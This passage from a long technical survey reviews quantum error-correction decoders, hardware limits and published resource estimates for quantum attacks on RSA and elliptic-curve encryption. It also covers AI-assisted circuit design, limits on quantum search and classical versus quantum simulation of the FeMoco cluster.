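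A decoder can also keep up with the data but still answer slowly. Like an assembly line, it can finish one cycle's data every microsecond even if each answer takes far longer to produce. AlphaQubit 2 has a delay of up to 500 microseconds. The philosopher Amit Hagar, in *sixty quantum scientists just admitted*, argues that planned chemistry calculations allow only 5 to 20 microseconds, whereas current superconducting decoders take about 60. This is a reasonable criticism of today's decoders, but faster hardware could probably fix the problem. *Design of a Quantum Error Correction Decoder Exploiting Temporal Parallelism* (2026) gives delays of around 10 nanoseconds for a dedicated chip that uses no neural network.

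### Tuning the machine and designing codes

A quantum processor needs constant adjustment because the best strength, timing and frequency for each qubit's control pulses drift as temperatures and defects change. Engineers normally stop the computer to recalibrate it, which is impractical for a calculation that lasts days.

In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025) used the error tests to guide the tuning. Their program makes small random changes to more than a thousand control settings at once, runs some cycles, and counts how often each test signals an error. It then shifts the settings towards the values that produced fewer errors. The method can separate the effects of so many settings because each test depends only on nearby operations.

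After experts had tuned the Willow chip as well as they could, the program cut the logical error rate by about another 20% at distance 5. By the scaling rule, that corresponds to physical error rates about 7% lower. In the Willow example, this would reduce the required distance from 63 to 57 and the size of each logical qubit from 7,900 to about 6,500 physical qubits. When the researchers deliberately made the settings drift, the program made the logical error rate 2.4 times more stable, or 3.5 times more stable when it also adjusted the decoder.

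The same tuning method brought a larger gain in an experiment that prepared "magic states", quantum states that supply the operations missing from the Clifford set. It improved the error rate and the share of usable attempts about tenfold. The program has not yet tuned a chip during a single long calculation. Its random changes are harmless when researchers restart the test each time, but they would add errors to a real calculation. In simulations the benefits outweighed these added errors, and learning took no longer for larger codes.

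AI has achieved less in designing codes. In *Optimizing Quantum Error Correction Codes with Reinforcement Learning*, Poulsen Nautrup, Delfosse and colleagues (2018) trained a program to modify surface codes until they reached a target error rate. In simulations with about 70 data qubits, it found solutions close to the smallest possible. No one has shown a comparable gain on hardware. The IBM team also searched by computer for the best error tests to add to its circuit, but used randomised search and hand-written rules instead of a learning system.

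A change to the hardware produced a much larger gain than any of the decoders did. Lavasani and colleagues used lasers to return leaked ions to their proper states, which cut the logical error fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. AI systems that could invent and test many such techniques would help far more than better decoding alone.

### Obstacles in the hardware

**Cooling and wiring** limit the size of superconducting machines. The chip sits at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, at the bottom of a refrigerator with several progressively colder stages. The cables that carry signals to and from the qubits also conduct heat inwards. Each stage can remove only a certain amount of heat, so the first stage to reach its limit determines how many qubits the machine can have.

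*Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* (Shresthamali, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical refrigerator supports about 100 physical qubits. A logical qubit made of 7,900 physical qubits would therefore fill about 80 refrigerators. Many groups are aiming for 10,000 physical qubits in a single refrigerator, which would hold one logical qubit of that size, or six that need 1,460 physical qubits each.

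Solving one heat problem tends to expose another. In older designs, heat from steel cables used up the available cooling at the coldest stages. Shresthamali and colleagues calculate that with better cables and refrigerators, the limit moves to a warmer stage, where amplifiers boost the signals from the qubits. Low-power amplifiers help only with suitable wiring, and in some cases the same amplifier can be the best or the worst choice depending on the wire. These are engineering limits, and AI could search the possible combinations of components much faster than people can, though somebody would still have to build and cool the resulting design.

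**Fabrication** becomes harder as patches grow. If 99.9% of the qubits on a chip worked, a patch of 7,900 would contain about eight dead ones on average, and fewer than one patch in 2,000 would have none. The code can work around a few dead qubits, but it then protects less well against errors. Microscopic defects in the material also shift over time and can disturb a qubit that worked when the chip was new.

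**Slow operations** are a drawback of using atoms and ions. A billion cycles take about 18 minutes on Willow, but would take nearly 12 days at a millisecond each. On Helios, errors during storage and transport account for an estimated 36% of the total, second to two-qubit operations at 43%. Faster transport would reduce both running time and errors, if it didn't disturb the ions more.

**Correlated errors** are the most serious threat to the scaling rule, which assumes that qubits mostly fail independently. Google tested for them with repetition codes, which are larger versions of the three-qubit code, up to distance 29. These codes catch only one kind of error but need far fewer qubits. As the codes grew, the logical error rate stopped falling at about one in 10¹⁰ cycles, because roughly once an hour a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once.

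In an earlier generation of chips, high-energy particles struck every 10 seconds or so and kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million. Google attributes the improvement since then to a change in the design of the superconducting junctions. It does not know what causes the hourly bursts of errors that remain. It recorded only six in 5.5 hours, so one chip would need about two weeks to record a few hundred. An AI investigating the cause would have to wait just as long, unless it could monitor many chips.

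### Can noise be controlled at scale?

Some sceptics think these obstacles reflect a deeper limit. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since 2006 that noise will prevent large quantum computers from working, and *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) returns to the idea. One argument outlined in The Quantum Insider's *Gil Kalai (Hebrew University / Reichman University): Why noise may doom quantum computers* (2026) is that correlated noise may defeat error correction.

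The other comes from the theory of computation. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), Kalai argues that medium-sized quantum circuits with a fixed error rate are very weak computers, too weak to beat ordinary ones. Qubits good enough for proper error correction would also be good enough to beat ordinary computers, so he concludes that neither goal can be reached. *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) accordingly predicted that the groups then pursuing these goals would fail.

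The prediction about error correction now looks wrong, at least for small codes. Willow and Helios both made fewer errors as their codes grew, following the rule engineers expected. Lavasani and colleagues looked for correlations between errors at different times and found significant ones only within a cycle and between neighbouring cycles. Correlated errors made up an estimated 17% of the error budget on Google's superconducting hardware, but the code still worked.

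Quantum computers have a more mixed record of beating ordinary computers. For example, a better simulation on an ordinary computer eventually matched IBM's 70-qubit run. But the simulation also confirmed that IBM's noisy machine had carried out 70 layers of operations and still produced a good approximation of the right state, which is hard to reconcile with Kalai's view that such machines are very weak computers.

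The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that his inner voice asking whether Kalai might be right "grows quieter, until now it can barely be heard". Hagar is less convinced, and argues that engineering can push the logical error down to about one in 10¹⁰ but no further. That matches the floor Google measured, but Google's previous floor was 10,000 times higher, and a better chip lowered it. Aaronson notes in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that Hagar, unlike Kalai, does not say that anything learned so far rules out a large machine.

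A version of Kalai's view could still be right if new correlated errors appeared in every type of hardware as codes grew. A distance-7 code is too small to rule that out. If Λ stayed at 12, a distance-13 colour code on about 250 ions would make roughly three errors in a billion cycles. At a millisecond per cycle, an experimenter would wait about four days for each error.

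## Breaking encryption: how better algorithms shrink the machine required

Better qubits would bring a useful quantum computer closer, and so would better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer qubits. Code-breaking provides the clearest record of these savings. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists a 2009 estimate that breaking a common type of encryption key would take 6.5 billion physical qubits and 410 days. The paper's own estimate was 20 million qubits and eight hours. By 2026 several designs needed about 100,000 qubits or fewer, though they assume hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated at that scale.

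### How a quantum computer finds a secret key

RSA encryption relies on a public number, *N*, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use *N* to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. In RSA-2048, a widely used version, *N* has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and no published method lets ordinary computers factor it in a useful time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that gets the primes indirectly, by looking for a repeating pattern. Choose a number *g*, raise it to successive powers, and keep only the remainder after dividing by *N*. With *N* = 15 and *g* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. The length of the repeat, *r*, leads to the factors because *N* divides the following product:

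*g*ʳ − 1 = (*g*^(*r*/2) − 1) × (*g*^(*r*/2) + 1)

In the example, *r*/2 is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. Subtracting and adding one gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, an ordinary computer quickly finds the factor that each bracket shares with *N*. A random *g* works at least half the time.

For RSA-2048, the period *r* can be a number with hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of all the exponents and compute all the remainders in one pass. Before the qubits are measured, a quantum Fourier transform cancels the weights of most outcomes and leaves those that carry information about *r*. The transform requires little computation, so nearly all the work is in computing the remainders.

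Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic, uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The secret key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *kP*, the sum of *k* copies of a standard point *P*. Shor's algorithm computes *aP* + *bQ* for all combinations of *a* and *b*. Increasing *a* by *k* and reducing *b* by one gives the same point again, so the repeating pattern reveals *k*. These keys usually have only 256 bits, because they are much harder for ordinary computers to break than RSA keys of the same length. The shorter numbers reduce the computation needed for the quantum attack.

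Researchers measure an attack by how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and it is a basic step in arithmetic. Each one uses up magic states, so these gates account for most of the running time.

### From 20 million qubits to under a million

Gidney and Ekerå assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected to its four neighbours, with one error per 1,000 operations. They also assumed that a round of error tests takes 1 microsecond and that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. Their design looked up precomputed results, so that one step replaced several multiplications, and used a version of Shor's algorithm with shorter exponents. These changes cut the number of Toffoli gates more than tenfold from earlier designs, to 2.7 billion.

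Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and reduced the machine to 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. Most of the saving comes from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher discovered in 2024. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needed at least 2,048 logical qubits. Their method works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, and adds only the leading digits of each result to a running total. Gidney's version needs about 1,400 logical qubits, down from over 6,000. He also reduced the method's gate count from 2 trillion to 6.5 billion.

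The machine also needs fewer physical qubits for storage. About 1,280 of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, and Gidney packs them into "yoked" surface codes, where extra tests that span many patches allow each patch to be smaller. An idle logical qubit then takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Without this change, the machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits. A newer way of preparing magic states, called cultivation, shrinks the part of the machine that makes them.

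However, the smaller machine takes about five days instead of eight hours. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a reduction of only a quarter. Gidney mostly reduced the number of qubits by accepting a longer runtime. That is a good trade for anyone trying to build the first such machine, because adding qubits is harder than waiting a few days.

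### Denser codes need more connections

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the company Iceberg Quantum, estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month, with the same error rate and cycle time that Gidney assumed. It replaces the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (QLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. Error tests in these codes have to link qubits that are not neighbours, so the design drops Gidney's assumption that only neighbouring qubits are connected.

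Those links are difficult to build on a superconducting chip. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Iceberg design connects each qubit to ten others, with wires that cannot all lie in one plane. It also notes that nobody has simulated the design's codes extensively or found an efficient decoder for them. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits on a flat grid would probably be easier to build than 100,000 connected this way.

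Neutral atoms can be moved, so they suit dense codes better. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) use codes that hold 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, plus more physical qubits for the error tests. They estimate that about 12,000 atoms could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography very slowly, and that 26,000 could do it in about 10 days. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 102,000 atoms and 97 days. The estimates assume a 1-millisecond cycle, while a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds per cycle.

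Estimates for other types of qubit are also low. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting devices that make one of the two main kinds of error rare, so the error-correcting code can mainly target the other. The paper also cites a trapped-ion design that would break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography in 26 days with 20,000 qubits.

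### Elliptic curves in minutes

Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Quantum AI, returned to the flat superconducting grid for an attack on 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. One version uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The gates would take 15 minutes if they ran one after another and each took 10 microseconds, the control system's reaction time. The researchers add 50% for overheads, which brings the total to about 23 minutes. With the same overhead, a version with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes.

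These times depend directly on the reaction time. At Hagar's figure of about 60 microseconds for current superconducting decoders, the 23 minutes would become about two and a quarter hours.

Google estimates that either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. For 1,200 logical qubits, that is about 400 physical qubits each, including the space for making magic states. The number is low partly because of yoked storage and partly because the calculation is short. Over 23 minutes, 1,200 logical qubits go through about 1.7 trillion qubit-cycles, compared with about 70 trillion in a single run of Gidney's RSA attack. Fewer cycles mean fewer chances for an error, so each logical qubit can have a higher error rate and a smaller code is enough.

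The main saving came from a way to add two points on the curve using fewer resources. The best earlier design with a low gate count needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and 9 million physical qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | same |
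| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | fast qubits with distant links |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | neutral atoms |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | flat superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days | neutral atoms |

### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

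Babbush and colleagues call superconducting, photonic and silicon machines "fast-clock", and neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines "slow-clock". Basic operations on slow-clock machines take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long.

The machine's speed affects what an attacker could steal. A person who spends bitcoin reveals a public key, and the network takes about ten minutes on average to record the payment. Half of the elliptic-curve calculation is the same for every key, so a fast-clock machine could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. Some thefts would therefore succeed before the network recorded the payment. A machine that needs ten days could attack only keys that are already public, such as those protecting about 1.7 million bitcoin in an old format.

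A slow-clock machine would need far more qubits to run fast enough. To finish in nine minutes, Google's design would use about 25,000 physical qubits to make magic states. With cycles 100 times slower, making them at the same rate would take 2.5 million. Webster and colleagues find a similar increase for RSA. With millisecond cycles and one error per 1,000 operations, finishing in a month would take 9.5 million qubits, compared with under 100,000 with faster cycles.

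### How much AI contributed

There is no record of AI contributing to the largest savings on the flat grid. In his 2025 paper, Gidney credits published ideas and thanks only people. In a later blog post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he says he found the better method of point addition himself. AI's role in the designs with denser codes is less clear, although Babbush and colleagues note that AI has recently sped up the search for such codes.

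Google kept its point-addition circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof that they existed. Two months later, the French researcher André Schrottenloher worked out a similar method from Google's earlier papers, with slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Google's announcement also led to a public competition in which AI agents did much of the work.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve a point-addition circuit. A program checked each entry and scored it by multiplying its logical qubits by its Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. By late July the best score had fallen 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, which was half the 2.99 billion scored by Google's circuit. The first entry was much worse than Google's circuit, so much of that reduction only brought the score down to Google's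 level. The task was also easier than in a real attack, because the competition supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A version adapted for the attack scored 1.96 billion, about a third lower than Google's.

AI has since done similar work with less human help. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude eight circuit-design tasks and a program that checked and scored its attempts. Claude reduced both qubits and Toffoli gates in seven tasks, and in the eighth it found a new design for modular inversion, the equivalent of division in elliptic-curve arithmetic. A quantum circuit cannot simply erase its intermediate results, because leftover traces would spoil the cancellation, so it has to undo the steps that produced them. This normally requires a record of every choice along the way.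 Claude's design recovers some of those choices from the remaining numbers, so the record can be shorter. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), the point-addition task ran for about 53 hours, and people only wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked for a wider search.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to reorganise Gidney's 2025 algorithm for breaking RSA. The largest saving came from sharing each table lookup among up to 24 primes instead of repeating it for every prime. Their circuit needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.4 billion for Gidney's. At 10 microseconds per gate, that would cut the time from about 18 hours to under three. But it requires a larger machine, with 2,433 logical qubits instead of 1,435.

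AI does well at these tasks because a program can test a circuit without a quantum computer and immediately give the AI feedback on how to improve its score. But Li and colleagues' circuit can fail with a probability of around one in 10 billion, which is too rare for random tests to catch, so they calculated a mathematical bound on the risk instead.

### An AI-found attack on lattice encryption

Governments and companies are already replacing RSA and elliptic curves with encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Much of it relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve a problem such as finding a very short route between two grid points. Many systems use lattices with extra structure, which makes the keys smaller but might also help an attacker.

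On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice encryption, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but far more slowly than an exponential. For *n* = 1,000, *n*³ is a billion, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

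The model found a new attack, which is a bigger intellectual contribution than shortening a known circuit. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards now coming into use, remain unbroken. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. In its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), released on December 3, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

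AI may also make a quantum computer unnecessary for some code-breaking. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that AI models have found a major weakness in elliptic-curve encryption itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed only that they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Without the details, outsiders cannot judge how practical an attack would be.

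### The machines are still unbuilt

Google's elliptic-curve design needs about 450 times as many qubits as IBM's Condor, a 1,121-qubit superconducting processor announced in 2023. The gap is smaller for neutral atoms. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms, and traps that hold 6,100 atoms but have not yet been used for computation. Their 26,000-atom design would have to combine such large traps with accurate operations and faster cycles.

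Algorithms cannot shrink the machine indefinitely, because an attack has to store its numbers in qubits. Long and colleagues report point-addition circuits that use as few as 813 logical qubits. Even with codes as dense as Cain and colleagues', storing that many would take about 2,900 physical qubits, and error tests, computation and magic states would require more.

In June 2026 Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at over 10% but not over 50%. Google has set a 2029 timeline for moving to post-quantum encryption (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). A more efficient algorithm could make the attack possible sooner by reducing the number of chips, refrigerators or lasers it needs, but engineers would still have to build them and keep errors as rare as the estimates assume.

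## What a large quantum computer would and would not speed up

Shor's algorithm breaks codes quickly because the numbers it works with repeat in a regular pattern. Most problems have no such pattern. A quantum computer helps only modestly when there is no pattern at all, as in searching a long list of possibilities for the one that works. Simulating molecules is more promising, since electrons obey quantum mechanics just as qubits do, but ordinary computers have recently become much better at it.

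### Searching a long list

Suppose a safe has *N* possible combinations and only one opens it. A conventional computer that can only try combinations needs about *N*/2 attempts on average. In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs found a quantum algorithm that needs only about √*N*. For a million combinations, that is about 785 attempts instead of 500,000.

The algorithm starts by giving every combination the same weight, 1/√*N*. It then repeats two operations:

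1. Test all the combinations at once, in a way that flips the sign of the correct one's weight without revealing which one it is.
2. Replace each weight with twice the average weight minus itself. This slightly shrinks the weights of the wrong combinations and increases the weight of the correct one.

With four combinations, every weight starts at ½. The first operation changes the correct combination's weight to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. The second changes the three wrong combinations' weights to 0 and the correct one's to 1, so a measurement always gives the right answer. With a longer list, each round initially adds about 2/√*N* to the correct combination's weight, which gets close to 1 after about (π/4)√*N* rounds.

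Any quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least roughly √*N* tests to find the right one among *N*. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this in a 1997 paper. In any one test, the squares of the candidates' weights add up to 1. Over *T* tests they add up to *T*, so at least one candidate gets a total of no more than *T*/*N*. If that candidate were the right one, the computer's final state would differ by at most about 2*T*/√*N* from the state it would reach if no candidate worked. The algorithm can't reliably find the candidate if this difference is small, so *T* has to be roughly as large as √*N*.

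*Quantum-Accelerated Wireless Communications* (2025) notes that the number of steps still grows exponentially, but the speed-up in effect halves the size of the problem. A quantum search through 2¹⁰⁰ cases takes about 2⁵⁰ steps. A more intelligent AI could not get around the theorem, but it might find a clue that rules out most of the cases, which would usually help an ordinary computer too.

### How long a search must be before the quantum computer wins

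Fewer steps don't always save time, because each quantum step is slow. If an ordinary computer checks *c* cases a second and a quantum computer checks *q*, they take *N*/*c* and √*N*/*q* seconds. The two times are equal when √*N* = *c*/*q*, which gives:

crossover time = *c* ÷ *q*²

Suppose one ordinary chip checks 10¹⁴ cases a second and the quantum computer checks 10⁴. They take equally long to search a list of 10²⁰ entries: a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The ordinary chip is faster on any shorter list. Against a thousand such chips, the quantum computer is faster only for searches that take it more than about 32 years.

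Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding chips does. Splitting a search among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster, because each one still needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of its share. A thousand quantum computers would bring the crossover with a thousand chips back to 12 days, but that comparison is fair only if a quantum computer costs about as much as a chip.

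Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made a similar calculation with assumptions that favour the quantum computer. They compared a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits to a single custom chip. The chip multiplies 550 trillion pairs of 16-bit numbers a second, and the quantum computer about 10,500. If testing a case took one multiplication, the quantum computer would overtake the chip after about two months. For it to do so within a million seconds (about 12 days), each test could use no more than 68 of the simplest logical operations, which is too few for any realistic problem.

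Bitcoin mining is a real search of this kind, in which miners look for an input that a scrambling function turns into a small enough number. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026), a study funded by BTQ Technologies, estimates that one test takes about 300,000 T gates, which are resource-intensive in the same way as Toffoli gates. If they ran one after another at 10 microseconds each, a test would take three seconds, and the quantum computer would overtake the ordinary chip in the example only after nearly 30 million years. A real machine could run many of the gates in parallel, but miners have only about ten minutes per block, so they would have to split the search among a vast number of machines. The study estimates that this would take about 10²³ physical qubits at the difficulty of January 2025.

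The crossover time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a machine 100 times faster would cut it by a factor of 10,000. Faster error correction could make some searches worthwhile, although *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, considers it unlikely that quantum operations will become faster than classical ones.

Hoefler and colleagues calculate that each test could include 2.8 million multiplications if an ordinary computer needed the fourth power of the number of quantum steps, instead of the square. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) also found fourth-power speed-ups much more promising than quadratic ones.

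Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, report a sixth-power speed-up for the related task of drawing random arrangements of many interacting magnets, with low-energy arrangements more likely than others. The usual quantum method would overtake ordinary hardware only after about 1,000 years. Their method, which also uses quantum physics to propose each new arrangement, would do so in less than a day. But they measured the speed-up on simulated systems of only 3 to 10 magnets, extrapolated to much larger ones, and did not compare their method with every ordinary technique. The result is a good reason to look for better algorithms, but weak evidence that this one would outperform ordinary methods in practice.

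### A limit that AI helped to prove

Problems with random data form a large class between blind search and problems with the repeating patterns that Shor's algorithm exploits. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that, if true, would mean quantum computers cannot exponentially reduce the number of data reads needed to answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the idea in terms of "looks" at a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can look at a combination of many positions. After *T* looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, in which no term multiplies more than 2*T* bits together. A small example is:

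probability of "yes" = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Bit 4 matters most, because the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 if it is 0 and between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1. According to the conjecture, every such polynomial whose value varies more than slightly has at least one influential bit, however long the string. If this is true, an ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit, and the number of bits it reads grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*.

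The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its research system on a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The theorem applies to all but a small fraction of possible strings. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it rules out a type of speed-up that most researchers already doubted.

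The theorem doesn't limit Shor's algorithm, because its data have a pattern, or the simulation of molecules, which generally doesn't involve reading a long string. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem with random data in which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks, but the task is to find a solution rather than to answer yes or no. The theorem also counts looks, not running time. An ordinary computer might need to read only a few bits but take a very long time to work out which ones.

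### Why some molecules are hard to simulate

How a molecule reacts depends largely on the energy of its electrons. These occupy orbitals that can hold two electrons each. Because electrons repel one another, their exact state can be a combination of every possible arrangement in those orbitals. In most stable molecules, one arrangement has most of the weight, so ordinary methods start from it and add corrections.

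That approach has trouble with FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. It is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which the fertiliser industry does at high temperature and pressure. The larger of two standard models of FeMoco has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, and the electrons can be arranged in more than 10³⁵ ways.

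Many of these arrangements have similar energies. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) count 35 patterns of metal atoms magnetized up or down. For each pattern, there are 18 ways to choose which iron atoms hold an extra electron and 125 (5³) ways to place those electrons, giving 78,750 starting points.

Chemists want to know the energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. An error of that size in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature. For the FeMoco model, 1 kilocalorie per mole is about one 14-millionth of the total energy.

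A quantum computer can store the electrons' state directly, using one qubit for each of the 152 places an electron can occupy. It then simulates how the state changes over time. If the state has a definite energy, its weights turn like clock hands at a rate proportional to that energy. An algorithm called phase estimation measures the rate to find the energy.

The computer has to start from a state that resembles the one with the lowest energy. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that researchers believe finding lowest-energy states is hard in general, even for quantum computers. FeMoco seems easier. Zhai and colleagues found a simple starting state that would give an energy close to the lowest about 45% of the time, so two or three runs would usually be enough.

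### How large a machine chemistry needs

The estimated computing resources needed for a FeMoco calculation have fallen even faster than those for code-breaking. Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, list a 2017 estimate of 50 trillion Toffoli gates for the smaller model, which has 54 orbitals. Their own method needs 1,137 logical qubits and 341 million gates, nearly 150,000 times fewer gates than the 2017 estimate. Much of the reduction came from more compact descriptions of how the electrons repel one another.

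Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, then packed the logical qubits more tightly on a flat superconducting grid. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, describe machines that need far fewer qubits, but they assume that one of the two kinds of error almost never happens. If that error happened once in 10¹¹ operations instead of about once in 10¹⁶, their smallest machine would grow from 6,808 qubits to about 12,000.

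AI has made a small contribution. Fu and Shang (2026), in *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*, worked with an AI coding agent to develop a circuit that uses fewer Toffoli gates for a step that accounts for much of the calculation. Their total Toffoli counts were 9.5–14.3% lower across eight molecules, but the new circuit contributed only 1.9–2.9 percentage points of that. The rest came from using simpler adders and correcting how earlier work had counted gates.

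In the chemistry task of the circuit-design experiment described earlier, Claude reduced the main part of a repeated step from about 55,000 gates to 15,000. But it was improving an older method, because the scoring program could not check the best one, which takes almost 100 times less computation overall. Fu and Shang's way of checking such circuits exactly might let AI search for improvements to the best method.

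| Estimate | FeMoco model | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, 2026 | 54 orbitals | 89,000 | under a month | flat superconducting grid |
| Low and colleagues, 2026 | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | same |
| Kroell and colleagues, 2026 | 54 orbitals | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | cat qubits |
| Kroell and colleagues, 2026 | 76 orbitals | 7,462 | 3.3 days | cat qubits |
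| Fu and Shang, 2026 | 76 orbitals | 4.5 million | 7.8 hours | flat superconducting grid |

### Ordinary computers have caught up on FeMoco

While these estimates were falling, ordinary computers solved both models. Kroell and colleagues note that the smaller one has been solvable since 2019. Zhai and colleagues solved the larger one in January 2026. They realised that FeMoco's lowest-energy state is close to one fairly simple state, rather than an intractable mixture of arrangements, and that the difficulty is picking that state out from thousands of similar ones. They ranked the candidates with methods that need little computation and used more demanding methods only on the best few.

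Their most demanding calculation took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, equivalent to 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer if the whole machine ran at full efficiency. The result has an estimated uncertainty of about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, but it relies on extrapolation and has no formal guarantee of accuracy. Avoiding the extrapolation would take an estimated 23 hours on Frontier under the same ideal conditions, compared with about eight hours on the quantum computer in the table's last row. A quantum computer could therefore still be useful for checking the answer.

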